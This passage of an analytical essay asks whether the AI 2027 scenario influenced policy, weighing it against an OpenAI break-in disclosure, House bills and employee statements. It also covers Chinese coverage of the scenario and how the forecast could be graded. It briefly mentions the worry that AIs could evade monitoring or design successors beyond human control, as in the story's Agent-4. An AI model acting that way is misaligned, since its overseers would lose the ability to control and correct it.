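or about 53 percent. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists for election predictions under fairly general conditions. But the forecaster has to know how readers will react. If the forecast instead made officials race harder, the sign of the last term would change, and nobody has measured even the sign for AI 2027.

Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped AI 2027 would start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures, and they planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The story reached Vice President Vance and, according to Axios, attracted attention among AI researchers. Some of those researchers work at the companies whose employees signed the July statement. That statement raises the same worry as the story, that AIs could design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. In November the team went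 further and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

The timing suggests that the break-in at the centre of OpenAI's disclosure, rather than AI 2027, prompted these reactions. AI 2027 had been public for more than 15 months when OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The two House bills followed within two days and the employees' statement within a week. Sponsors of both bills cited the incident, and the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act also pointed to the export controls on Anthropic's models. The Act's clause on AIs that evade monitoring comes close to describing Agent-4, but safety researchers had worried about such behaviour long before the story. The story may have helped some readers recognise what they were seeing in July, but that influence is very hard to separate from the effect of the incident.

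Readers in China may have received a different story. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that a mainstream outlet had left out the race with the United States, though the analysis cautions against generalising from a single case. A reader of that version could worry about misaligned AI without learning that AI 2027 predicted Beijing would nationalise its AI industry. If Chinese officials relied on such coverage, the forecast was unlikely to affect that decision.

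Any influence would also make the forecast harder to grade. The team's November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the team asks for one in the same post. If companies pause in 2027 and superintelligence arrives years later, the team and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast would have been right without the pause. One way to check would be to compare AI's measured progress before the pause with the team's predictions for the same months.
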